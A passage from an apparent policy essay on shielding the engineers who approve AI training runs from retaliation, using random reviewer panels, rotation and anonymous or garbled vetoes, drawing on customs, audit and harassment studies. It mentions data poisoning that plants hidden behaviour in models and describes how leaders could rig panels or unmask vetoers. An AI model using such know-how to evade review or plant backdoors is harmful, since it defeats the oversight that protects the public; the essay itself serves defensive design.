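| 7 or more | 10% | 71% |
| 8 or more | 4% | 56% |
| 9 or more | 2% | 41% |

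Starting an inquiry at six departures seems reasonable, even though it would cause a false alarm about once every five years. An unnecessary inquiry might take a few weeks of somebody's time, while undetected retaliation could lead an approver to sign off a tampered model. The company should not treat six departures as proof against any particular manager.

Collecting data for longer also helps. With 40 such engineers each year for three years, the company would detect a doubling in their departures about nine times in ten, but it might have trained many models by then. A larger group shortens the wait. If 100 of Boeing's 1,000 unit members refused something in a year, Boeing could detect a doubling nearly nine times in ten from that year's records alone.

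Pay is often more informative than departures, because everyone who stays has a raise to compare. If raises have a standard deviation (a measure of how much they vary between people) of two percentage points, the company would have about an 80% chance of detecting an average shortfall of 0.9 points among the 40. It should also compare ratings, bonuses, promotions, assignments and layoff rankings, although each added comparison makes it more likely that at least one will look suspicious by chance.

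A difference could still have causes other than the veto. Engineers who veto runs may be more senior, more critical of the company or more attractive to other employers, and any of these could make them more likely to leave. Comparing each person with colleagues of the same seniority, specialty and earlier ratings would account for some of this, and comparing their own ratings before and after the veto would account for more.

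Successful intimidation could also make the figures look better. If most approvers become too frightened to veto anything, only five may do so the next year, and perhaps none of those five leaves. The company therefore needs to count vetoes too, though the count might also fall because the engineers who prepare datasets have become more careful. To distinguish between these causes, it could adapt the FAA's alternating weeks by sending a random half of datasets to outside reviewers. If the outsiders refused 8% and the company's own approvers refused 2%, the company should investigate the difference.

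A company with 40 approvers may have only ten who vetoed anything that year. It would expect one of them to leave, and by the 5% standard it would need four departures to count the result as notable. Even if the departure rate doubled, the company would detect the change only 12% of the time, so a reassuring result would mean almost nothing.

The company could still learn something from each case. An independent director could read the ten people's reviews from before and after their vetoes, ask who had contributed to the ratings, and have someone who did not know about the vetoes rate the same work again. In the SPEEA case, the most important evidence was the manager's reported admission about who had asked for the poor ratings, which no statistical test would have found. Several companies could also pool their figures through a regulator or another trusted body. Four companies with ten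 such people each would have the 40 in the table.

Even at a large company, departure statistics could miss the retaliation that matters most. A leader who wants one tampered run approved may need to remove only two or three approvers, and two extra departures among 40 would look like an ordinary year. Statistics can reveal a habit of punishing people who object, but detecting a single targeted removal requires reviewing the case itself.

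### What an AI company would lack

The FAA vets Boeing's approvers, can hear from them directly, and took their side in the dispute over the 777 and 787. It can also take approvals back from the company, as it did with airworthiness certificates. At an AI company, the highest authority an approver can appeal to is usually the board, and no US agency has to approve a training run before it starts. If pay and layoff rankings could still expose Boeing's approvers to retaliation despite the FAA's support, AI approvers would probably need stronger contractual protection to be equally secure. An outside body with power over training runs would help them more than another internal hotline.

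Unit members also have written standards to apply. A member who refuses to approve an aircraft can name the requirement it fails to meet, and another engineer can check the claim. AI approvers have no comparable body of rules for how much documentation a dataset needs, or when a reward is too easy to exploit, so a manager could more easily describe a refusal as poor judgment and lower the approver's rating for it. Even at Boeing, a disagreement over non-mandatory guidance took about six months to settle.

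A company can't quickly write standards as detailed as those in aviation, but it could start with a few that are easy to check. It might require a documented source for every dataset, or a second reviewer for every change to the reward, and have the board committee approve any exception. An approver who refused a dataset with no documented source would then be applying a rule adopted before anyone knew whose project it would delay. Some of the most important refusals will still depend on judgment, because someone planting a secret loyalty would presumably make sure to follow the written rules. The company would have to protect approvers who make those refusals too.

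## Drawing reviewers from a protected pool and rotating them

A leader who knows months ahead which engineer will review a training run has time to persuade, frighten or replace that engineer. The company can make this harder by choosing a small panel of reviewers for each run at random, just before the review, from a larger review pool of protected approvers. The leader would then have to win over much of the pool to be confident of getting the signatures. No AI company has publicly described choosing reviewers this way, so the evidence comes from customs inspectors, pollution auditors, bank staff and judges.

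### The procedure and how leaders could rig it

To decide who is qualified, the company would first list the skills a reviewer needs, such as tracing where a dataset came from or working out how a model might exploit a reward, and test candidates on them. Leaders could write requirements that suit their allies, for example by demanding three years on a team that the chief executive picked. They could also toughen the requirements just before members they find difficult come up for renewal. Both would be harder if all staff could read the requirements and somebody outside management marked the tests.

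Choosing reviewers at random from the pool achieves very little if the chief executive appoints its members. The independent directors could appoint them instead, or the company could draw lots among everyone who has qualified and is willing to serve. A lottery leaves less room for favouritism, though leaders could still discourage people they distrust from applying.

The company draws a review panel only after a team has submitted the exact data, code and reward it plans to use in a run. If leaders learned the names first, they could wait for a friendly panel before adding anything improper. They could still shrink the pool before the draw by submitting the run while several reviewers likely to object are on holiday, or by giving those reviewers a small task on the project so that the rule against reviewing one's own work excludes them. If 12 members of a pool of 30 would approve anything,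 excluding nine of the other 18 raises the chance that all three panel members come from those 12 from 5.4% to 16.5%.

Leaders could also tamper with the draw, as insiders at Madagascar's main port appear to have done. Official rules required the port to assign import declarations to inspectors at random. In *Corruption in Customs*, Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues (2021) found that about 10% of declarations involved an inspector and a customs broker who were paired far more often than chance would explain. These declarations carried a higher risk of tax evasion, yet the inspectors cleared them faster and recorded less fraud. The researchers did not observe bribes, but they think brokers paid IT staff or the port manager to get the inspector they wanted.

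The customs service then handed the draw to an outside organization, and the suspicious pairings almost disappeared, but they returned within a few months. IT staff had apparently been switching off the link to the outside organization for short periods, which kept 7.2% of declarations out of the draw. The researchers discovered this by comparing the full list of declarations with the list the outside organization had received.

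If an outsider runs the draw, the AI company should also give them an independent way to count its training runs, such as records of which jobs used large amounts of computing power. The outsider could then spot a run that had no panel, though perhaps only after it had started.

Once the company has drawn the panel, each reviewer examines the run and approves or vetoes it. Leaders who can't choose the reviewers may still control what they see and how long they have. They could provide a summary instead of the dataset, or deliver thousands of pages on Friday and demand an answer by Monday. The rules should give the panel direct access to the material, set a minimum number of days for review, and count silence as a veto.

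The company then logs the decision and identifies exactly what the panel approved, usually with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of a file. Otherwise a leader could get approval for a clean dataset and train on a different one. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, built release software that checks whether each piece of evidence matches the current version, comes from an authorized signer and follows the current policy. It blocked eight of the nine manipulations and faults they tested, such as reusing old evidence or declaring a project low-risk to avoid some checks. Software that only verified signatures blocked three.

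The ninth got through because a check depended on a file that nobody had listed as relevant, so changing that file did not trigger a new check. In 31% of the 714 public AI pipelines that Mukhopadhyay and Nalla examined, reusing old results would at some point have missed a change of this kind. For important runs, having a panel approve the whole package again is probably safer than relying on a list of what has changed.

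Even a perfect log can't prove that the company trained on what the panel approved. Banerjee and Aarne point out that this is hard to check during training, because the weights keep changing and there is no fixed version to compare them with. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) partly solves this with an efficient way to check how a developer trained a model and whether particular data was included. Liu and Sharma tested it on models with up to 2 billion weights, far fewer than the largest models have.

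After a veto, the team needs to be able to fix the problem and try again, but a leader could also resubmit the same run until a friendlier panel is drawn. Berg, Puri and Rocholl, in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, found similar behaviour among loan officers whose pay depended on how much they lent. Approval depended only on factual data about the borrower, and officers made repeated attempts to get applications over the cut-off. Loans that took more attempts were more likely to default. A resubmitted run should therefore go back to the panel that refused it, with a list of every change and the number of earlier attempts.

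Courts sometimes use the same defence. Lawyers challenging Alabama's ban on transgender care for minors dropped their case after it went to a judge they did not want, then filed a new one in a neighbouring district. According to ABA Journal's *Federal judge sanctions 3 LGBTQ rights lawyers*, the new case went to the same judge, who granted the emergency order they wanted but later sanctioned three of the lawyers for judge shopping. Sending the case back to the same judge removed the advantage of refiling immediately, which the sanctions did not. Maher (2026), in *Attys Rip Judge-Shopping Sanctions As Bid To 'Rewrite' Rules*, reports that two of the lawyers were still fighting the sanctions on appeal in January 2026.

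### The odds of a compliant panel

Suppose that leaders want approval for a tampered run, and that some members of the pool are compliant reviewers, who would approve it. If any panel member can veto, the run gets through only if every member is compliant. For a pool of N people, c of them compliant, and a panel of k, the chance of this is

C(c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of different groups of k people that one can pick from n.

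With a pool of 30 reviewers and a panel of three, there are 30 × 29 × 28 / 6 = 4,060 possible panels. If six of the reviewers, a fifth of the pool, would approve anything, only 6 × 5 × 4 / 6 = 20 of those panels are made up entirely of such reviewers. The chance of drawing one of them at random is 20/4,060, or about 0.5%.

If leaders can draw a new panel after every veto, their chance of getting at least one compliant panel in n draws is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance that a single panel is compliant. If p is 0.5%, ten draws raise the chance to about 5%. With 12 compliant reviewers in the pool, p is 5.4% (220 of the 4,060 possible panels), and ten draws raise the chance to about 43%.

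The team has to submit its material before the draw, because a leader who could see the names first would wait for a fully compliant panel, and no independent reviewer would examine the tampered run. By the same arithmetic, a company that draws 200 panels a year from a pool with six compliant members has a 63% chance of drawing at least one such panel. If the leader has to submit first, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one independent reviewer will examine the run.

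These figures assume that independent reviewers always spot tampering, which is too optimistic. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models with up to 13 billion weights, and a reviewer could easily overlook 250 documents among many millions. If each independent reviewer misses the tampering one time in five, and their misses are unrelated, the chance of approval with six compliant reviewers in the pool rises from 0.5% to 4.3%. If they miss it half the time, the chance is 21%. At that miss rate, better tools for inspecting data would help more than having fewer compliant reviewers in the pool.

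The company could estimate how many bad datasets its reviewers miss by adapting canary testing, which Banerjee and Aarne recommend for data filters. In canary testing, a developer plants known malicious samples and checks whether the filter catches them. For reviewers, somebody outside management would occasionally add a deliberately corrupted dataset to the queue, then block it whatever the panel decided. This would expose careless reviewers, but probably not a competent one who approves bad datasets only when leaders ask.

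### Why appointments matter as much as dismissals

Increasing the number of compliant reviewers from six to 12 makes a compliant panel 11 times as likely, and a leader may be able to do this without dismissing anyone. If 10% of the pool leaves in a normal year and the leader fills every vacancy with a compliant reviewer, the pool will have 12 in about three years. Unlimited resubmission helps the leader almost as much, because ten draws from the original pool are about as likely to produce a compliant panel as one draw from a pool with 12 compliant reviewers. Protection from dismissal alone would prevent neither tactic, so the scheme must control appointments and resubmissions as carefully as dismissals.

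However, the fastest way to pack a group is to dismiss its current members first. In June 2025, US health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the government on vaccines. Past secretaries had usually appointed members on a rotating basis, after scientific and medical organizations nominated them and officials vetted them, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CDC clears path for 2nd vaccine advisory panel overhaul*. Kennedy said the change put public trust ahead of any agenda for or against vaccines. The new committee voted to end universal recommendations for COVID-19 and hepatitis B vaccines, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention adopted the changes.

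NPR's *Federal judge halts RFK Jr.'s changes to children's vaccine policies* (2026) describes the new members as largely critics of vaccines, though the administration's lawyers argued that the changes came from a different interpretation of the data. On 16 March 2026 a federal court suspended the appointments and all the new committee's votes, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Court order presses pause on new ACIP committee* (2026). The order was preliminary and came nine months after the dismissals. An order that took that long would come too late to stop many training runs.

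Leaders can also change a group's membership gradually, which is harder to object to. After President Trump took office in 2017, the share of academics on the Environmental Protection Agency's main scientific advisory board fell from 77% to 50%, according to Government Accountability Office (GAO) figures reported by the American Institute of Physics. GAO (2019) found notable changes in the composition, regional mix or turnover of four of the agency's 18 advisory committees. It did not assess whether their advice changed, and a new administration may have good reasons to want different expertise. Gradual changes to an AI company's review pool would be similarly hard to object to, because each appointment might look reasonable on its own.

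Random panels make this kind of packing somewhat easier to detect. New and long-serving members should be assigned similar runs, so a persistent gap between their veto rates would probably come from the reviewers themselves. But with 200 panels of three a year, each of the 30 members would review only about 20 runs, and it could take years to tell whether a reviewer who rarely vetoes is compliant or happened to be assigned runs that deserved approval.

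### What a single-member veto costs

Giving every panel member a veto protects against compliant reviewers, but it also lets one reviewer's mistake stop a sound run. If each reviewer wrongly blocks 2% of sound runs, independently of the others, a panel of three blocks 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%, and a panel of five blocks about 10%. A company that reviews 200 sound runs and changes a year would wrongly block about 12 with panels of three and 19 with panels of five.

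Under majority rule, hardly any sound runs would be rejected, because two of the three reviewers would have to make the same mistake. But a leader would then need only two compliant reviewers instead of three. This table compares the options for a pool of 30, again assuming that independent reviewers always spot tampering.

| Panel and rule | Tampered run approved, 6 compliant in pool | Tampered run approved, 12 compliant in pool | Sound runs blocked |
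|---|---|---|---|
| Three members, one veto blocks | 0.5% | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Three members, majority decides | 9.4% | 35% | 0.1% |
| Five members, one veto blocks | 0.004% | 0.6% | 9.6% |
| Five members, two vetoes block | 0.3% | 6.8% | 0.4% |
| Five members, majority decides | 4.1% | 30% | 0.01% |

For important runs, it seems better to keep the single veto than to require two vetoes from a panel of five. Requiring two vetoes from five people protects about as well as a single veto on a panel of three and blocks far fewer sound runs, though it takes two more people's time. But it can't stop tampering that only one member notices. A panel might include just one person who really understands how models exploit rewards, and that person could see a problem that the other four can't. Someone hiding a secret loyalty would try to make it hard to notice, which makes this situation more likely.

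A mistaken veto doesn't have to end a run. The reviewer gives written reasons, the team responds or fixes the problem, and if they still disagree, the independent board committee decides. If this takes a week on average, 12 mistaken vetoes in 200 reviews would cause 12 weeks of delay in total. Most teams could tolerate a week's delay to a dataset change. The same delay would be far more expensive for a large run with its hardware already waiting, so the company should schedule those reviews early.

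The company could let a majority decide on minor changes. Leaders would then have a reason to describe a major change as minor, much as in the false risk rating that Mukhopadhyay and Nalla tested, so someone other than the team or its managers would have to decide which rule applies.

### Specialists and the order of assignment

A random draw works best if any member can review any run, which is rarely the case. US law has dealt with this problem since the 1940s. Administrative law judges decide disputes inside federal agencies, and the U.S. Code's *Appointment of administrative law judges*, 5 U.S.C. 3105, requires agencies to assign them to cases in rotation "so far as practicable". This makes it harder for an agency to choose a sympathetic judge for a particular case.

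In 1953 a group of these officials, then called trial examiners, argued that each case had to go to the next available examiner on the list. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, holding that agencies could consider a case's difficulty and an examiner's experience, since grading examiners by skill would otherwise have little point. The government's lawyers had cited the Civil Aeronautics Board, where the examiners who heard safety cases held pilots' certificates and those who heard economic cases had quite different qualifications.

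Matching reviewers to cases by expertise is sensible, but it gives some discretion back to whoever classifies the case. It also makes a group easier to capture. Suppose only eight members of a pool of 30 can judge a reward, and all three panel members must come from those eight. If three of the eight are compliant, the chance that they make up the whole panel is 1 in 56. If the panel were drawn from all 30, the chance would be 1 in 4,060. The company could instead give one seat to a specialist and draw the other two from the rest of the pool. The three compliant specialists could then never fill a panel, although two of its members would know less about rewards.

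For AI reviews, drawing lots is also better than taking turns. When reviewers take turns, anyone who has seen the list knows who comes next, so a leader could delay a tampered run until it would go to reviewers likely to approve it.

### Evidence on random assignment and rotation

A limit on how long reviewers serve does little if the people under review choose their replacements. In the Indian state of Gujarat, polluting factories had to commission a yearly environmental audit, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But the plants chose and paid their auditors, and the going price was often lower than the cost of a proper audit.

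Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, tested an alternative in a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly chose 233 plants for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. In the new system, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee of about $960 from a central fund, and had experts recheck 20% of the auditors' visits. In the second year, they also paid more accurate auditors more.

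Under the old system, auditors reported 73% of their readings for airborne particles as just below the legal limit, compared with only 19% in the rechecks. Under the new system, the figures were 39% and 14%. The auditors' reports were still too favourable, but much less so, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

This is the strongest evidence for independent assignment, because the researchers chose the plants at random and checked the auditors' reports against separate measurements. However, they changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so we can't tell from the results what assigning auditors at random achieved by itself. An AI company that picked its review panels at random but let the head of training set the reviewers' bonuses would be copying only part of the reform.

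Rechecking would also do less for an AI company than it did in Gujarat. If an organization rechecks a random fraction ρ of its decisions, the chance that n bad ones all escape is (1 − ρ)^n. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla apply this formula to AI releases. At Gujarat's rate of 20%, a reviewer who approved ten tampered changes would escape only 11% of the time, but one who approved a single tampered run would escape 80% of the time. The company should recheck all its largest runs and a random sample of the rest.

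Rotation is supposed to work partly by breaking up long relationships. Abbink (1999) tested this in *Staff Rotation*, a laboratory experiment in Bonn, mostly with students. In each of 30 rounds, a player acting as a company could pay another acting as an official, who then made either an honest decision or one that helped the company at everyone else's expense. When the pairs changed at random every round, a company could no longer reward a helpful official in the next round. The average bribe was 44% lower than in an earlier experiment with fixed pairs, and officials made the harmful decision in 14% of rounds instead of 43%.

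In later experiments, rotation generally affected how officials behaved, but its effect on the people offering bribes is less clear. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) found that companies offered bribes just as often under rotation, but officials accepted fewer of them. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries returned the favour less often when dealing with strangers.

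This only partly carries over to an AI company, because rotation separates a reviewer from a project's manager but not from the chief executive, who can reward a helpful reviewer long after the panel has finished. The equivalent in Abbink's experiment would be changing the officials while the same company kept making the offers. Rotation should therefore help most against pressure from project managers. Protecting reviewers from a chief executive depends more on who controls their pay and promotion.

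Rotation also means that a successor will look at the same work. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) studied a large bank in Argentina whose policy was to move loan officers to new borrowers after about three years. The officers rated the borrowers they managed, so a bad rating reflected badly on the officer. Near the end of the second year, borrowers with the best and second-best ratings defaulted equally often, after allowing for other banks' ratings. Near the end of the third year, when a successor might soon arrive, their default rates differed by 28 percentage points.

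The change appeared even among officers who ended up staying with their borrowers, which suggests that expecting a successor made them more honest. Officers had good reason to report bad news themselves, because their careers suffered two to four times as much when a successor exposed it.

An approver who signed off a dataset in January may be similarly reluctant to mention a flaw they notice in it in June. A new member of the pool has no such reason to stay quiet, so the company could ask each one to re-examine a few of their predecessor's approvals. This would help catch mistakes that approvers hide, but the bank study did not test whether rotation also helps staff resist a leader.

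### Terms, exits and the return to ordinary work

If all 30 members' terms ended together, whoever controlled appointments that year could choose the entire pool. Staggered terms slow this down. With three-year terms, ten members leave each year. A leader who filled every vacancy with a compliant reviewer would raise the chance of a compliant panel from 0.5% to 9% in the first year and 38% in the second. With two-year terms, the chance would reach 20% in the first year. Staggering gives others only a little time to notice. Staggering also depends on protection from removal, since the vaccine committee's rotating appointments did not help once the secretary had dismissed everyone.

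Rotation creates a new risk of retaliation when a reviewer's term ends. A reviewer who blocks a manager's run in March may be working for that manager by September and getting a performance review from them in December. Most reviewers would think about this before casting a veto, especially in the last months of a term. With ten members leaving a year, the problem would come up regularly. Keeping panel members' names secret would not eliminate it, because colleagues might guess who had served.

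The company could let reviewers who rotate out choose their next team and, for two years, bar any manager whose run they had vetoed from supervising or rating them. It should continue their protection from adverse action for the same period. Leaders could also promise a reviewer a good job afterwards, so the board committee should see any unusual promotion in the first year. These measures would not work very well for narrow specialists, because someone who works on rewards, for example, may have nowhere else to go if the company has only one rewards team.

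Permanent reviewers would avoid the problem and know more about the company's data and past mistakes. But long service has risks. In Madagascar, inspectors who had worked at the port longer were more likely to take part in the suspected scheme. Engineers who spend ten years only reviewing would probably also lose touch with how their colleagues train models.

Reviewers who rotate out take expertise with them that may be hard to replace. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, studied the mandatory rotation of loan officers and found that it could hurt performance. They argue that when the relevant information is hard to verify, the bank can't tell whether the old officer or the new one caused a bad result, so both have less reason to make an effort. Much of what an approver knows is also hard to verify, such as a suspicion that one data supplier is careless. An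 approver with a month left might not pursue that suspicion, and the successor might never hear of it.

New members also take time to learn. If a reviewer needs six months to become fully useful, a pool of 30 would have about five members still learning at any time under three-year terms, seven or eight under two-year terms, and 15 under one-year terms.

Drawing a new panel for every run makes it hard to target particular reviewers, and it loses no expertise because everyone stays in the pool. Term limits add a smaller benefit and remove experienced reviewers, so the terms should be fairly long. Three years seems reasonable, although none of these studies compares different lengths for this kind of work. Departing members should leave written notes on their unresolved concerns. They should also finish any review they have started, because otherwise a leader facing a difficult panel could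 delay the run until its members' terms ran out.

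## Recording vetoes without naming who cast them

If the company draws each panel at random, leaders can't know in advance who will review a training run. After a veto, though, they usually know which three people were on the panel, and a reviewer who expects to be punished for objecting may approve the run instead. Hiding who cast the veto makes objectors harder to punish. But it is hard to stay anonymous in a group of three, and secrecy can also protect careless reviewers and dishonest managers. The research comes from garment workers, central bankers and judges, so any application to AI approvers is an inference.

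### Four ways to hide a name

The simplest method is to give the names to a third party outside management, such as a law firm or the standing arbitration panel. A reviewer votes in the third party's system, which checks that the reviewer is on the review panel, stores the name with the vote, and tells the company only whether the run may go ahead. Because the names are recorded, the third party can later check whether people who vetoed runs got smaller raises or left more often.

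Reviewers have to trust the third party, however. Boeing's staff doubted that their company's confidential channel was anonymous, and using a channel outside the company may not be enough to win reviewers' trust. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, cite research in which people were no more willing to report to an external hotline with strong safeguards than to an internal one with weaker safeguards. They think formal anonymity offers little protection when only a few people could have known about the misconduct.

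In a secret ballot, the voting system checks that each person is allowed to vote and marks them as having voted, but stores the vote separately, with no name or time, and publishes the total when everyone has finished. If a panel of three reports three vetoes, even the total reveals how each member voted, so the system should publish only whether there was at least one veto. Reviewers also have to trust whoever runs the software, since that person could secretly link votes to names or change the count.

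A group signature is a code that proves a veto came from somebody entitled to cast it, without revealing who. It builds on ordinary digital signatures, which *A quick intro to ring signatures* explains in plain language. With an ordinary signature, each reviewer has a private key, which is a secret number, and a matching public key that anyone can look up. To sign a veto, the reviewer's software combines the text with the private key to produce a long string of characters. Anyone can use the public key to confirm that the matching private key produced the string, but working out the private key from the public one is impractical.

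In one type, called a ring signature, the software combines the reviewer's private key with the public keys of the other panel members. The signature passes the check only if one of the group's private keys produced it, and it doesn't reveal which one. The other members only have to publish their public keys in advance. The people who run the log can't forge a veto because they don't have any of the private keys.

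Some group signatures have an administrator who can reveal the signer, while in a basic ring signature nobody can. Fraser and Quaglia's *Report and Trace Ring Signatures* proposes a scheme in between, where signers stay anonymous unless someone reports malicious behaviour. With the scheme in *Traceable Ring Signature*, everyone can see if the same person has voted "yes" twice on the same issue, so one reviewer couldn't pose as two.

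These tools have had little practical use. *Today's ring signatures and related tools* points to the cryptocurrency Monero as the only real example of their use, and notes that whistleblowers lack a network of keys tied to real people. An AI company whose approvers already sign changes with their own credentials would have such a network. But the cryptography can't hide which laptop sent the veto or who was reading the files the night before, so approvers would need to vote from a device that the company doesn't monitor.

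Garbling hides real vetoes among false ones. After the panels vote, software that an outsider controls randomly adds vetoes to some of the runs that nobody vetoed. Managers can see which runs have a recorded veto but not which vetoes are real, so every run with a veto needs a second review.

### How a leader can still guess

Suppose one member of a three-person panel vetoes a run, and management knows who was on the panel. A leader who blames one of them at random will be right a third of the time, but leaders usually know more about the members. If one member has a reputation for strictness and seems five times as likely to object as each of the others, the chance that this person cast the veto is 5/(5 + 1 + 1), or about 71%.

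Compliant reviewers can remove the remaining doubt about who cast a veto. If two of the three panel members would approve anything, they can both tell the leader that they approved, which leaves one suspect. With six compliant reviewers in a pool of 30, about 9% of random panels would have exactly one independent member, and with 12 the figure is 29%. On these panels, a veto depends on that one person's willingness to object, and anonymity gives them almost no protection.

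A signature scheme would make this worse if it let panel members prove that they had not signed a veto, because a leader could ask all three for proof and see who failed to provide it. *It wasn't me! Repudiability and (Un)claimability of Ring Signatures* (Park and Sealfon, 2019) examines whether members of a group can prove that they did not sign something. The company should choose a scheme in which nobody can. All the reviewers could still say that they had approved, including the one who cast the veto.

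A second veto by the same person makes them easier to identify. Suppose similar wording convinces a leader that one person vetoed two runs that went to different panels. If the company draws each panel of three at random from a pool of 30, there is an 86% chance that this person is the only member the two panels share.

Even if nothing links the vetoes to each other, patterns build up over a year. Suppose that 29 of the 30 reviewers each veto 3% of the runs they see, one vetoes 25%, and each sits on 20 panels a year. About six of the strict reviewer's 20 runs would end in a veto. Among 20 runs that went to other panels, the expected number is below two, and the chance of six or more is below 1%. A leader with a list of panels and results could identify the strict reviewer without anyone leaking a name.

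Written reasons may be the easiest way to identify who cast a veto. If a veto explains that a model could earn a high reward by deleting the tests it fails, and only one panel member works on rewards, the project team will know who wrote it. An AI tool could disguise the author's style, but the reasons would still reveal their expertise, because the team needs the technical details to fix the problem. The panel could discuss every concern together before voting and issue joint reasons, which would make the author less obvious to outsiders, but compliant colleagues on the panel would still know who had raised the concern.

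Increasing the number of suspects helps more. If management doesn't know which pool members are on a panel, it has 30 people to consider, but the panel must then ask its questions through an intermediary and open files through a shared account. The company could send each of the largest runs, which it should recheck anyway, to two panels and announce only the combined result. This table shows how often a leader's best guess would be right if one person cast the veto.

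| What the leader knows | Chance that the best guess is right |
|---|---|
| The panel has three members, all equally likely to object | 33% |
| One of the three seems five times as likely to object as each of the others | 71% |
| Two of the three approved, and the leader believes them | 100% |
| The veto came from one of two panels of three | 17% |
| The veto came from someone in a pool of 30 | 3% |

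### Why false vetoes can protect real ones

Chassang and Padró i Miquel provide the theory behind garbling. In their model, one person, the monitor, sees whether another, the agent, is misbehaving and can report it to a principal, who decides whether to intervene. The agent can see an intervention but not the report, and threatens to punish the monitor if the principal intervenes. They give the example of two police officers on patrol. If one commits misconduct, only the other could have reported it, so anonymity does not protect the officer who reports.

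If the principal intervenes only after a report, the agent can silence the monitor with a threat it never has to carry out. An intervention would prove that the monitor had reported, so the monitor keeps quiet and no intervention follows. If the principal sometimes intervenes without a report, the agent has to punish some monitors who kept quiet to keep its threat credible. Those punishments are a burden on the agent, and monitors gain less by keeping quiet because they may be punished anyway.

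The important quantity is λ, the number of times more likely an intervention is after a report than without one. With the payoffs that Chassang and Padró i Miquel use in one illustration, the monitor will still report if the threatened punishment is no larger than

(4λ − 1) / (λ − 1)

If a report doubles the chance of intervention, the agent has to threaten a punishment of more than 7 to silence the monitor. If a report makes intervention ten times as likely, a threat above 4.3 is enough. Once the agent's own loss from punishing people is counted, the model's conditions imply that the monitor will still report as long as λ, the factor by which a report multiplies the chance of intervention, is no more than about 9.7. The best policy in this illustration is to intervene in half of the cases with a report and in about 5% of those without one.

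An AI company has less freedom, because a real veto must stop the run every time. To keep λ at 9.7, it would have to add false vetoes to just over 10% of the other runs. The payoffs are invented, so this figure doesn't show what rate a real company should use. But the model implies that a company needs more false vetoes if leaders can punish people with little harm to themselves, and a manager risks almost no harm by giving someone a slightly worse performance rating.

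### The experiment in Bangladesh

The best evidence that garbling works comes from a large clothing manufacturer. For *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues arranged telephone interviews, outside working hours, with 2,245 workers at two of its factories in Bangladesh. Interviewers asked workers whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harmed or sexually harassed them in the past year. The researchers randomly assigned workers to answer directly or through a garbled system, which recorded every "yes" as a "yes" but also recorded 20% of "no" answers as "yes". Interviewers explained this beforehand.

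An older technique asks respondents to add the false answers themselves. They roll a die in private, and if it lands on certain numbers, they say "yes" regardless of the truth. But frightened people can ignore the die and say "no", and the more of them do this, the more incriminating a "yes" becomes. Having the system add the false answers avoids this problem, because some "yes" answers will appear even if every worker says "no".

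In the comparison group, where workers answered directly, 1.5% reported physical harassment, 1.8% sexual harassment and 9.9% threats. Garbling raised these rates by 4.4, 4.8 and 4.5 percentage points after the researchers corrected for the false answers, so reports of physical and sexual harassment nearly quadrupled. Leaving out questions about the worker's team and supervisor, which is closer to ordinary anonymity, had no clear effect by itself, and neither did friendly conversation before the sensitive questions.

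Deniability may not have caused the increase. The script for the garbled interviews also included an assurance that the system made it safe to report a problem, which may have been enough to persuade some workers. To check, the researchers asked both groups directly about another sensitive subject, supervisors who obstructed requests for leave. The two groups gave similar answers, which suggests that the garbled group did not simply trust the interviewers more. The researchers still regard the question as open, and propose testing a version that uses the same reassuring words but guarantees only one false answer in 100.

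One interviewer understood the procedure for entering garbled answers but didn't follow it, and the researchers had to discard the interviewer's 101 interviews. An AI company would likewise depend on whoever adds its false vetoes, and would need someone else to check that person's work.

The workers also took less risk than an approver would. Senior managers received only overall results, and no supervisor faced an investigation because of an individual answer. A veto stops a particular manager's project, so that manager has a stronger reason to find out who cast it.

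### What garbling would cost an AI company

Suppose that 3% of training runs draw a real veto, fewer than in the earlier examples, and that the software records false vetoes for 10% of the others at random. Out of 1,000 runs, 30 would have a real veto and 97 a false one, so about 24% of recorded vetoes (30 of 127) would be real. For a panel of three, the chance that any particular member had cast a recorded veto would fall from 33% to 8%. For the member who seemed five times as likely to object, it would fall from 71% to 17%.

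A company that reviews 200 runs and changes a year would have about six real vetoes and 19 false ones. Each false veto would require a second review. With panels of three, this would add about 58 individual reviews to the 600 the pool already does. If each second review took a week, the false vetoes would cause 19 weeks of delay in total. Boudreau and colleagues argue that an organization should respond to such uncertain reports only in mild ways, such as sending a manager on a training course. A second review seems mild enough, unless it leaves expensive hardware idle.

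Garbling is hard to combine with written reasons. If only real vetoes come with reasons, anyone who sees the file can tell which vetoes are false. If the second panel sees no reasons at all, it may miss what the first reviewer found. The outsider could instead give every second panel a list of questions to investigate. The questions would be based on the reviewer's reasons if the veto was real, but if it was false, somebody else or an AI system would have to write questions good enough to fool experts.

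The second panel's findings can also reveal that the first reviewer cast a veto. Suppose second panels confirm a problem after half of the real vetoes, but find one in only 1% of the falsely marked runs. If a second panel confirmed a problem, the chance that the original veto was real would then be 94%. Garbling therefore best protects reviewers who were wrong or whose concerns are hard to confirm. Those who were right get less protection, though a confirmed fault would help them defend the veto if they had to.

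False vetoes also make it harder to notice when approvers have stopped objecting. The board could estimate the share of runs with real vetoes by subtracting 10 percentage points from the recorded share and dividing the result by 0.9. With 200 runs, however, the estimate could easily be off by five vetoes when the true number is six. The outsider should therefore tell the independent board committee the true total, without names.

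Garbling is most practical for frequent, inexpensive reviews, such as those of small dataset changes. For the largest runs, sending everything to two panels gives reviewers some protection without stopping any run needlessly.

### How openness changes committees

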